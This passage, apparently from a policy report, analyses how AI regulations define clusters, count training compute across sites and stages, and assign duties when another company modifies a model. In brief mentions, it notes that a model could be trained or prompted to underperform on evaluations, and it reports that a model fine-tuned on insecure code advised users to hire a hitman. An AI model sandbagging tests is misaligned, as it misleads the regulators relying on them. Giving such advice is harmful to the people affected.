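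Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a far lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. The executive order's threshold was about 6,000 times higher. Under the treaty, chips count as one cluster if any of these is true: they are in the same place, sufficiently fast connections join them, or their owners have networked them to perform workloads together. Only the first criterion depends on location, so chips at different sites can still count as one cluster.

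The pooled run that produced Covenant-72B shows how much the threshold matters. Each contributor needed at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would have required every contributor to register, even if nobody recognized the pool as a single cluster. The executive order would have required none of them to report, and the whole pool would have been far below its threshold even with all the chips in one building.

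A low threshold also covers many owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A university department or a small company can afford two servers, and a 16-chip cluster running at a third of its rated speed would take about 60 years to perform 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues accept this burden because their treaty is meant to prevent certain training altogether, which requires accounting for nearly all the world's AI chips. A government that only wants early notice of the largest projects would collect many reports it didn't need.

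The export rule of November 2026 takes a middle position. It applies to datacenters that supply a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies, with the threshold set at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that the count can cover either one datacenter or several "linked data centers," which their operators have networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

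| Definition | When separate sites count together | Capacity threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Never | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024, never final) | When "data center networking" above 300 gigabits per second connects them | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 |
| Scher and colleagues (2025, draft treaty) | When fast links connect them, or when their owners network them to perform workloads together | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
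| Export rule (November 2026, in force) | When they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole | TPP of 12 million | 760 |

The two most recent definitions depend on what the sites do together, which is the better approach now that developers can train over slow links. It gives owners less certainty than a test of network speed, which they can apply once, because two sites may work together on one job and separately on the next. A drafter can reduce this uncertainty by basing the definition on whether the owner has set up the sites so that they can share a training job. The owner then has to reassess only when it changes the network or the software, not with every new job.

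The wording of the November rule also leaves some cases unclear. Sites that exchange a model's weights every 20 minutes arguably replicate data, but they may not balance workloads the way a cloud company does. Another unclear case is a customer that rents from two unrelated operators and connects the sites with its own software. Morrison Foerster identifies the aggregation method as a key issue for companies to raise in public comments, which the government is accepting until January 19, 2027.

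### Datacenters

Several companies can be involved in one datacenter, as at Microsoft's Georgia site. QTS, which built it, can report how much electricity the site draws. Microsoft can report how many chips it has installed and who rents them, but only the developer can report which training run the chips are being used for. A law that places duties on "the operator" has to define which of these companies is the operator.

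The company that controls the chips is usually the best choice for duties about capacity and customers. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025, never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026, shows what such a company could report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's terms required large datacenter companies with a special international authorization to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and to announce plans for datacenters in countries new to them. Some of these companies could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside a list of approved countries. The calculation included chips owned by parents and subsidiaries, so a company could not get a second allowance by opening another site or subsidiary.

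Datacenter companies that rent out chips can also have know-your-customer duties, similar to those of banks. Toner and Fist suggest a light version, in which providers check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute and have them state what they plan to do with it. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who used the service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have had to check identities too. The rule was still a proposal when President Biden left office a year later, and it would not have required reports on American developers.

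The export rule of November 2026 goes further in some respects. An exporter needs a license if it knows that controlled chips are going to a datacenter, anywhere in the world, that will supply computing above the threshold to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If a datacenter takes on such a customer later, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a license. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. Datacenters that already served such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

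The rule covers remote use, which no location check would detect. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia and uses them from abroad, the chips stay at their approved address and pass every inspection. To find such customers, datacenters and exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns each customer. The threshold is also fairly strict when measured by how much training it allows. At a third of their rated speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the EU's threshold for a model.

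However, the license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online store shows each shopper. Whether the exemption applies depends on what the customer computes, which the operator cannot learn by counting chips or checking ownership. The operator needs a statement from the customer or some way to monitor the work. Drafters who add use-based exemptions to a hardware rule will repeatedly face this problem.

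### What one provider can learn, and what several could learn together

The developer in the earlier example performs 6 × 10^25 operations in each of two rented datacenters. Each provider knows how many chips the developer rents from it, for how long and at what price. It can calculate an upper limit on the operations performed, and it may notice that the developer exchanges data with an outside address. It does not know how many chips the developer is using elsewhere, or whether those chips are working on the same model.

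Kryś and colleagues think a provider might detect a divided training run from how much data its chips exchange and with which addresses. But a low-communication run leaves little traffic to detect. The contributors to INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and an ordinary customer might move a large file that often. Kryś and colleagues conclude that detection will be difficult unless cloud providers share information, and in 2025 they judged that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

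The providers could share their records by each reporting to the regulator, which would add the two figures. That way, they would not have to tell competitors about their customers. For the total to be correct, the reports have to identify the customer's ultimate parent, so that two subsidiaries of the same company are counted together. They also have to use the same unit of compute and cover the same dates.

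The reporting threshold has to be well below the threshold for the run. If providers reported every customer who might have used more than 10^25 operations, the regulator would receive two reports about this developer. To avoid being reported, a developer would have to split a run of 10^26 operations across at least ten providers.

Even then, the regulator would know only how much compute one customer had used. The customer might have trained three unrelated models, or used most of the compute to serve users. A high total is a reason to ask the developer how it used the compute. The providers' records make the answer easier to check because they set an upper limit on the compute the developer can report.

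Two groups would remain outside the system. Companies such as Google train on their own chips, so there is no separate provider to report on them, and a law has to require the same figures from the companies themselves. Contributors to a pooled run may also not be customers of any provider. Toner and Fist warn that if the duties made large clusters of advanced chips too burdensome to use, developers might find ways to train on scattered or less advanced chips, which would be harder for a regulator to track. Nobody knew how practical this was when they wrote in 2023, but it has become more practical since, which strengthens the case for keeping these duties light.

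### Divided training still needs the chips

A developer can stay below any per-site legal threshold by spreading hardware over more sites. This does not reduce the total amount of hardware needed, and Kryś and colleagues argue that controls on compute therefore remain relevant. To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 35,000 H100s running at a third of their rated speed, whether they are in one building or fifty. Dividing the run may increase that number. With the original DiLoCo method and eight sites, an equally good model would require more than 50,000 because training would be less efficient.

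Those chips are expensive. According to Kryś and colleagues, fast memory alone often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced ones. They expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, partly because these companies can adopt any improvement that small decentralized projects discover. A government that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit how much training a buyer does without knowing where it happens, much as a government can limit emissions by regulating fuel suppliers instead of inspecting every car.

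This argument is strongest for buyers a government wants to deny chips entirely. Even for them, enforcement is incomplete. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. For a developer that may legally buy as many chips as it can afford, scarcity limits the size of its models but does not require it to test them or tell anyone about them.

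The limit also loosens over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of a stock 16 times as large after three years. Supply controls can give a government more time, but a regulator still has to count the operations used to train a particular model to know whether it has passed 10^26.

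## Count the compute of one training run across sites and stages

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the chips used, or from the size of the model and its training data. Both calculations are simple, and neither depends on where the chips are. Deciding which operations belong to the run is harder, because developers now spend large amounts of compute on work that improves a model without directly changing its weights.

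### Two ways to estimate training compute

The hardware method starts from what the chips could have done at full speed and reduces it to what they did:

C = N × H × U × L

C is training compute, N is the number of chips, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and L is the length of the run in seconds. U is utilization, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilization at 20 to 60 percent for language models.

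The architecture method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and the training algorithm needs about four more to work out how to change the weights. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models P includes only the active weights.

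The formula leaves out some operations, such as part of the extra work that long texts require, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The gap between the two methods is larger. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both results, partly because a large gap would prompt a regulator to look for a mistake or omission.

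Both methods count every operation equally, whatever its precision, unlike the TPP score in export controls. A developer using the hardware method still has to enter the peak speed for the precision used in training.

### A run across four sites

Suppose a developer trains one model at four sites. Each site has 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. The chips run at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each site then performs

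20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

and the four together perform about 2.5 × 10^26.

| Measure | One site | All four sites | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the run | 6.2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 (California's SB 53) |
| Peak operations per second | 2 × 10^19 | 8 × 10^19 | 10^20 (Executive Order 14110, revoked) |

The run is well above 10^26 operations, although no site reaches that number. The project falls below the cluster threshold even if a regulator treats all four sites as one cluster, because that threshold measures how fast the chips are, not how long they run. These results do not depend on the exact utilization. At 20 percent, the whole run would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and at 60 percent each site would perform only 9.3 × 10^25. Each site's share does exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

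A company that rents out one of the sites may not know the utilization, in which case it can calculate only the upper limit, about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A duty to report customers who could have performed 10^26 operations would therefore cover all four sites, but a duty based on operations actually performed would cover none.

The architecture method gives the same total if the model has 1 trillion active weights and the developer trains it on about 41 trillion tokens. If each site processes a quarter of the tokens, its share is again about 6.2 × 10^25.

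Comparing the two estimates can help a regulator notice missing sites. Suppose the developer submits hardware records from only one of the four sites but gives the token count for the whole run. The estimates will differ by a factor of four, whereas the gap was at most a factor of two in research cited by Erben and colleagues. If only one site is missing, the estimates differ by a factor of 1.33, which is within the normal range. To find that site, the regulator would need reports from datacenter companies.

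### What the EU counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) then has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Act's explanatory text, cumulative compute includes the compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

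The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how to apply this. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pretraining run starts. Any later development by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A provider therefore cannot treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate models with separate compute totals. A different rule applies when an unrelated company modifies the model, based on whether the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

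Within the model's lifecycle, providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to its capabilities. Because the test is whether the compute contributes to capabilities, it doesn't matter whether the chips are in one building or four.

The Commission also says that when a developer averages or merges several sets of weights into one model, the total must include the compute used to train all of them. This matters for methods such as DiLoCo, which combine copies trained at different sites. A developer that argued each copy was a separate model would still have to add up the compute used to train them.

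Erben and colleagues proposed their own counting rules, and the two approaches agree on most points:

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out if other models could use the data |
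| Training models that the developer then merges | Count | Count, but include any shared base model only once |
| Training a larger model for a smaller one to imitate | Leave out | Leave out, but count the larger model's work during the smaller one's training |
| Research experiments that the developer discards | Leave out | Leave out |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Leave out | Leave out, since they do not change the weights |

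Erben and colleagues suggest a different rule for when a developer combines several finished models into a new one, for example as components of a larger network. They would count only the component with the most training compute, because the combination may not be much more capable than its parts. Ten components with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25, not 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this could let a developer hide compute. Applying the same rule to the copies in the four-site example would reduce the total from 2.5 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^25. Adding the components, as the Commission does, is safer for training across sites.

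A provider has to estimate the total before it starts the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining the calculation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. It may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith could have performed slightly more than 10^25.

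These rules had not changed much by late 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment took effect in July, but the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mainly concern deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on some intimate images, not the compute threshold. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes enforcement that starts with technical discussions with companies. Providers and officials will probably settle many disputes over counting in those discussions, and other drafters cannot easily learn from the results.

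### Disputes over what belongs in the total

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a drafter using a compute threshold must answer. Each can be answered in several plausible ways, so two US states could use the same threshold and still disagree about whether it covers a given model.

Generating a token of synthetic data takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If a developer generates ten answers with a model the same size as the one being trained and keeps the best one, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training on that answer. If it keeps one answer in a hundred, generation takes about 33 times as much.

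Erben and colleagues would leave out most of the compute used to generate synthetic data because synthetic data resembles any other dataset. A developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model, and an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which fits the Act's explanatory text better. This approach also avoids a large gap in the count if a developer uses a whole site to generate data.

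The Commission's approach has two weaknesses. A developer that buys private data may not know how much compute the seller used to generate it. Read literally, the exclusion for public data also covers data that a developer generates itself and then publishes, although publishing the data doesn't change what the model learns from it. A drafter could limit the exclusion to public data that the developer had no part in generating.

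When a run fails partway, the developer usually resumes from a saved copy of the weights and loses the work done after that copy was saved. The hardware method counts the lost work unless the developer subtracts it. The architecture method leaves it out if the developer counts only the tokens that shaped the final weights. Under the Commission's general rule, the lost work should not count because it did not contribute to the finished model. Compute spent on a new technique that fails to improve the model still counts if the developer keeps the resulting changes to the weights.

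If the four-site run lost five days of work, that work would amount to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's entire threshold but less than 6 percent of the run. Ordinary equipment failures matter even less. A GPU failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, which reduced utilization by an estimated 1 percent. Few runs will be close enough to the threshold for lost work to matter, so a rule could let developers count it to save them the trouble of separating it.

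In reinforcement learning, whether to count the compute used to generate attempts can change the total by a large factor. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so generating moves used more than 99 percent of the compute. They would count all of it because the moves depended on the model's abilities at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

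The Commission's rules lead to the same result. They count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including discarded samples, and a model's attempts are data of this kind. For INTELLECT-2, the rules therefore count the 80 percent of the computation done on machines that never changed the weights. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. It does not list the compute used to run that model, which would seem to count under the general rule.

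This dispute has become more important as the later stages of training have grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that these stages accounted for about 20 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

With continual learning, a model's total training compute keeps growing after release. Suppose a provider releases a model after 8 × 10^24 operations and then spends 3 × 10^23 a month updating it. The model crosses the EU's threshold in the seventh month, without any new run that an outsider would recognize as large.

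Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a definition covering such models might include all the compute used to run them, so that the total would measure popularity. The Commission's guidelines offer a way to avoid this by counting the compute used to update the weights, even after release, and excluding the compute used to answer users' questions unless the provider trains the model on the answers. This distinction will be harder to apply to a model that adjusts its weights during every conversation. For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider should notify the regulator when it commits to a training program that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

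**Models designed by other models.** Suppose a developer uses a model above the threshold to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design using little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the new model should inherit the first one's status, and what should happen if human researchers also contributed.

The Commission's wording is unclear about research done by AI systems. It excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans," such as compute used for exploratory research. If an AI system runs the experiments and applies the lessons itself, the exclusion may not apply, and the general rule could cover the compute of the whole research program, which would be very hard to calculate. A drafter could instead exclude all research that gives the new model neither weights nor training data, whether humans or AI systems conduct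 it, and require the developer to tell the regulator if it used an AI system to design the model. The regulator would then know to test the model even if its compute was low.

### The training run as a trigger

The main advantage of using training compute as a trigger is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. According to Erben and colleagues, the estimate is very uncertain three to 12 months ahead, when the developer is planning its infrastructure. The developer can estimate the total with high confidence when it commits chips to the final run, usually between a few days and two weeks before the start. Training then typically takes two to six months. Test results arrive only after that, and a developer could train or prompt a model to do badly on the tests.

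Training compute also tracks cost. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, so a threshold at that level exempts most small developers, at least until computing becomes cheaper.

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, Dean Ball challenged the idea that a compute threshold could still work when training is distributed. He pointed out that developers can divide 10^26 operations in many ways. His main example was a rule requiring datacenters to identify any customer who uses enough compute to train a covered model. If the threshold applies to each facility separately, developers know how much compute they can use at one facility without being identified. Ball did not expect leading companies to divide their training to avoid being identified, but he thought others might.

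The four-site example shows that he was right about thresholds for individual facilities. His argument does not work against a threshold for the whole run, because dividing the run among sites does not reduce its total compute. It does make that total harder for the regulator to verify, so distributed training weakens checks at datacenters more than it weakens a threshold based on the whole run.

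Ball was also unsure whether developers could divide a run among datacenters with different owners. The training of Covenant-72B has since shown that they can, though only for a model far below the frontier.

The other objections would apply even if all training took place in one building. One is the weakness that o1-mini exposed, which later small reasoning models have made worse. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months of o1's release, and training o3-mini probably took fewer than 10^26 operations. The EU's counting rules add to the problem because when a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total leaves out the compute used to train the large one.

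Erben and colleagues reply that the AI Act does not rely only on compute. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is a good answer for models already on the market, but it does not give the regulator advance notice, because the Commission has to find and assess a model before designating it.

A related objection concerns inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models often do better with more of it, so the same weights can be more or less capable depending on how much compute a user gives them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the EU threshold can cover this source of capability unless the Commission stretches the phrase about cumulative training compute "quite far."

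Erben and colleagues would count the compute spent on reasoning that a developer uses to train the model, but not the compute spent on reasoning when customers use it. This keeps the count manageable, since the developer cannot know before training how much compute its customers will use, but it leaves part of the risk unmeasured. A regulator that uses training compute as a first filter can reduce this gap by requiring developers to test their models with generous amounts of inference compute.

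Training methods also become more efficient. Ball gives the example in Hyperdimensional of GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion weights when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion weights could match the original on key benchmarks. Ball argued that a fixed threshold covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper, but that raising the threshold to exempt them would also exempt models as capable as those the government originally wanted to regulate.

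Erben and colleagues avoid the dilemma because they would use the threshold only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not every model with a particular ability. Efficiency gains undermine this use less because developers have tended to use them to build better models, not to reduce their spending. If an ability remains dangerous after it becomes cheap, the government needs another rule for the many models that will have it.

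Even with this narrower purpose, a fixed threshold soon covers too many models. Erben and colleagues projected that between 25 and 2,007 models would exceed 10^25 operations at dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26, but Epoch AI's projections suggest that this would not keep the number of covered models between 10 and 20 for long.

They also considered tying the threshold to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of this kind would adjust automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan for, and the leading companies could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

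The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

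Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and publishing the range in which it is likely to move. A developer about to begin a run of several months could then judge whether the finished model will be covered.

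## Decide when a modified model becomes someone's new model

Counting cumulative training compute is fairly straightforward when one developer does all the training, but harder when a second company trains the finished weights further. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes programming software, released a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) from the Chinese company Moonshot, but according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch post did not say so. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced a day after the launch, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorized commercial partnership.

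Cursor did substantial training of its own. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes further pretraining on data that emphasized code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor used the same recipe and starting weights for its next model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A law has to specify whether Moonshot or Cursor is responsible for such a model, and whether to add the two companies' compute together.

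### How one model comes from another

Fine-tuning, further pretraining and reinforcement learning all adjust a model's existing weights. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the data and the effects. A law that counts one but not the other invites disputes over which label applies to a given training run.

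In distillation, a smaller "student" model takes on the behavior of a larger "teacher" but not the teacher's weights. The student may start from random weights or from an unrelated model. If it starts from an unrelated model, it has two ancestors, one that supplied its starting weights and one that supplied its behavior. Merging combines the weights of several models with the same design, most simply by averaging them.

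Added compute works best as a measure when a company simply continues training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much extra training makes a detectable difference, using a scaling law in which prediction error falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is training compute. Measured error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for an improvement of 2 percent. That requires multiplying the compute by

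0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding 14.4 percent. They round this up to 15 percent and propose counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold once it exceeds that share, whether in one step or several. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so almost all of it would stay outside the count.

Some modifications that take little compute matter more than this calculation implies. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that drastically improved performance on certain tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without making it more capable. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) gives the example of a published model fine-tuned on insecure code. The resulting model wrote insecure code and also advised users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

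A distilled student's own training compute doesn't fully reflect what it gains from its teacher. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Another student, MiniMA, used 50 times less compute. They recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could count as 2 × 10^26. Because these estimates vary so widely, any fixed multiplier would be badly wrong for many models. Developers could more easily comply with a duty to name the teacher.

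Merging models uses almost no compute. Averaging two models with 70 billion weights each takes a few hundred billion operations, which one H100 could in principle perform in less than a millisecond. Training the two original models took trillions of times as much compute.

### Europe's one-third test

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The threshold is relative to the original's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more operations.

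A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead. If the original counts as a model with systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it is a third of the 10^23 operations above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose, or about 3.3 × 10^22. That much computing costs roughly $23,000 at the price Erben and colleagues estimated.

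The new provider has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large modification.

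Suppose a provider publishes a model after 3 × 10^25 operations, and five unrelated companies modify it in turn. Each adds 9 × 10^24.

| Company | Compute in the model it received | Its addition, as a share of the first model | Its addition, as a share of the model it received | All additions so far, as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 23% | 60% |
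| 3 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 30% | 19% | 90% |
| 4 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 30% | 16% | 120% |
| 5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30% | 14% | 150% |

The guidelines do not specify whether "the original model" is the first in the chain or the one each company received. Either way, each company's addition here is below a third, so none of the five becomes a provider, although the last model has taken two and a half times as much compute as the first. The second company would exceed the threshold if the Commission added successive modifications together, but the guidelines do not call for this. They are also unclear about a single company that makes several modifications, each below a third. Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could still apply its general principle, but a company could not predict when it would.

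The result reverses if the companies cannot find out or estimate how much compute the first model took. The limit for each company is then 3.3 × 10^24, and all five become providers of models with systemic risk. The number of new providers can depend on whether the original provider discloses this compute figure. The European Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the facts that providers must document for the authorities, but not among those they must give to downstream companies. A modifier can work out the figure from the number of weights and training tokens, but only if it knows both.

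Another gap is that a smaller chain can cross the threshold for systemic risk without anyone having to report the total. If an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The company does not become a provider, because it added only 31 percent of the original compute. This can happen with any original model trained with more than 7.5 × 10^24 operations.

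Comparing the models' behavior would avoid some of these problems. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, propose testing both models on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences in their scores:

d = |C₁ − C′₁| + |C₂ − C′₂| + … + |Cₙ − C′ₙ|

C stands for the original model's scores and C′ for the modified model's. If each of the five companies raised one score by 4 points, the last model would be 20 points from the first. A regulator could measure this difference by testing only the first and last models, without knowing what each company had changed.

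Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to policymakers. Their method, like any test of a finished model, gives no advance warning, and a comparison of capabilities could miss a change like the one that followed training on insecure code. They suggest also comparing propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, but leave that to later work. They also describe using compute as a cheaper proxy, once experiments have established how well it predicts changes in behavior. Compute could then serve as a first filter for modifications too, with behavioral tests used afterward to confirm or remove the duty.

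### California's two approaches

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Smaller modifications would generally have produced a "covered model derivative," and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

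Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier draft that drew the line at 25 percent of the original model's training compute. The fixed amount that replaced it equaled 30 percent of the compute for a model at the threshold, but only 6 percent for a model the size of Grok 4. A company modifying Grok 4 would therefore have become responsible under SB 1047 long before it reached the EU's one-third test.

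SB 1047 also had two drafting problems. First, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, fine-tuning apparently counted only if the starting model was already covered, so a company that fine-tuned a model from 9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations could have argued that the bill did not apply. Second, the bill defined a derivative to include a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably did not intend to leave out such copies, which are the most common kind of modified model.

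SB 53, which California enacted, has no separate threshold for modifications. In the codified text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model's compute includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." This clearly covers a developer that keeps training its own model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, but that does not settle how to count compute when a different developer modifies the model.

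Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes it. Company B downloads it, adds 3 × 10^25 and publishes the result, and company C then adds another 3 × 10^25. The weights reflect 1.2 × 10^26 operations in all. The clause supports at least three totals for C's model:

- 1.2 × 10^26, if all the training behind the weights counts
- 9 × 10^25, if only A's original run and the modifications by C, as "the developer," count
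- 3 × 10^25, if the original run also has to be the developer's own

The model is a frontier model only on the highest total, and even then there may be no duty-holder. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to meet the threshold. C could argue that it used only 3 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The state could reply that the threshold has its own counting rule, which adds the compute of the earlier run to C's. C seems to have the better argument, because the definition refers to what the person used, and on that reading the frontier model would have no frontier developer.

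A legislature could prevent this by defining the developer as whoever performs the training that takes a model past the threshold, counting all earlier training of its weights. Only C would then owe the duties, but it would need to know how much compute A and B had used.

### New York's amendment and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. An amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed that version before it took effect. The replacement does not mention distillation and copies California's clause on modifications almost word for word. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A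 distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations will be outside the law, however powerful the model it was distilled from.

The amended act does allow a "person" to be a "group of persons acting in concert." If A, B and C had planned their contributions together, New York could treat them as one developer that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but not if they were strangers who had found one another's models online.

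The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, has a similar counting clause but replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification." It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition makes sense for deciding when a developer must assess its model again, but it does not fit a clause about compute. Releasing weights takes no training, while further pretraining can take a great deal of compute without changing how the developer deploys the model.

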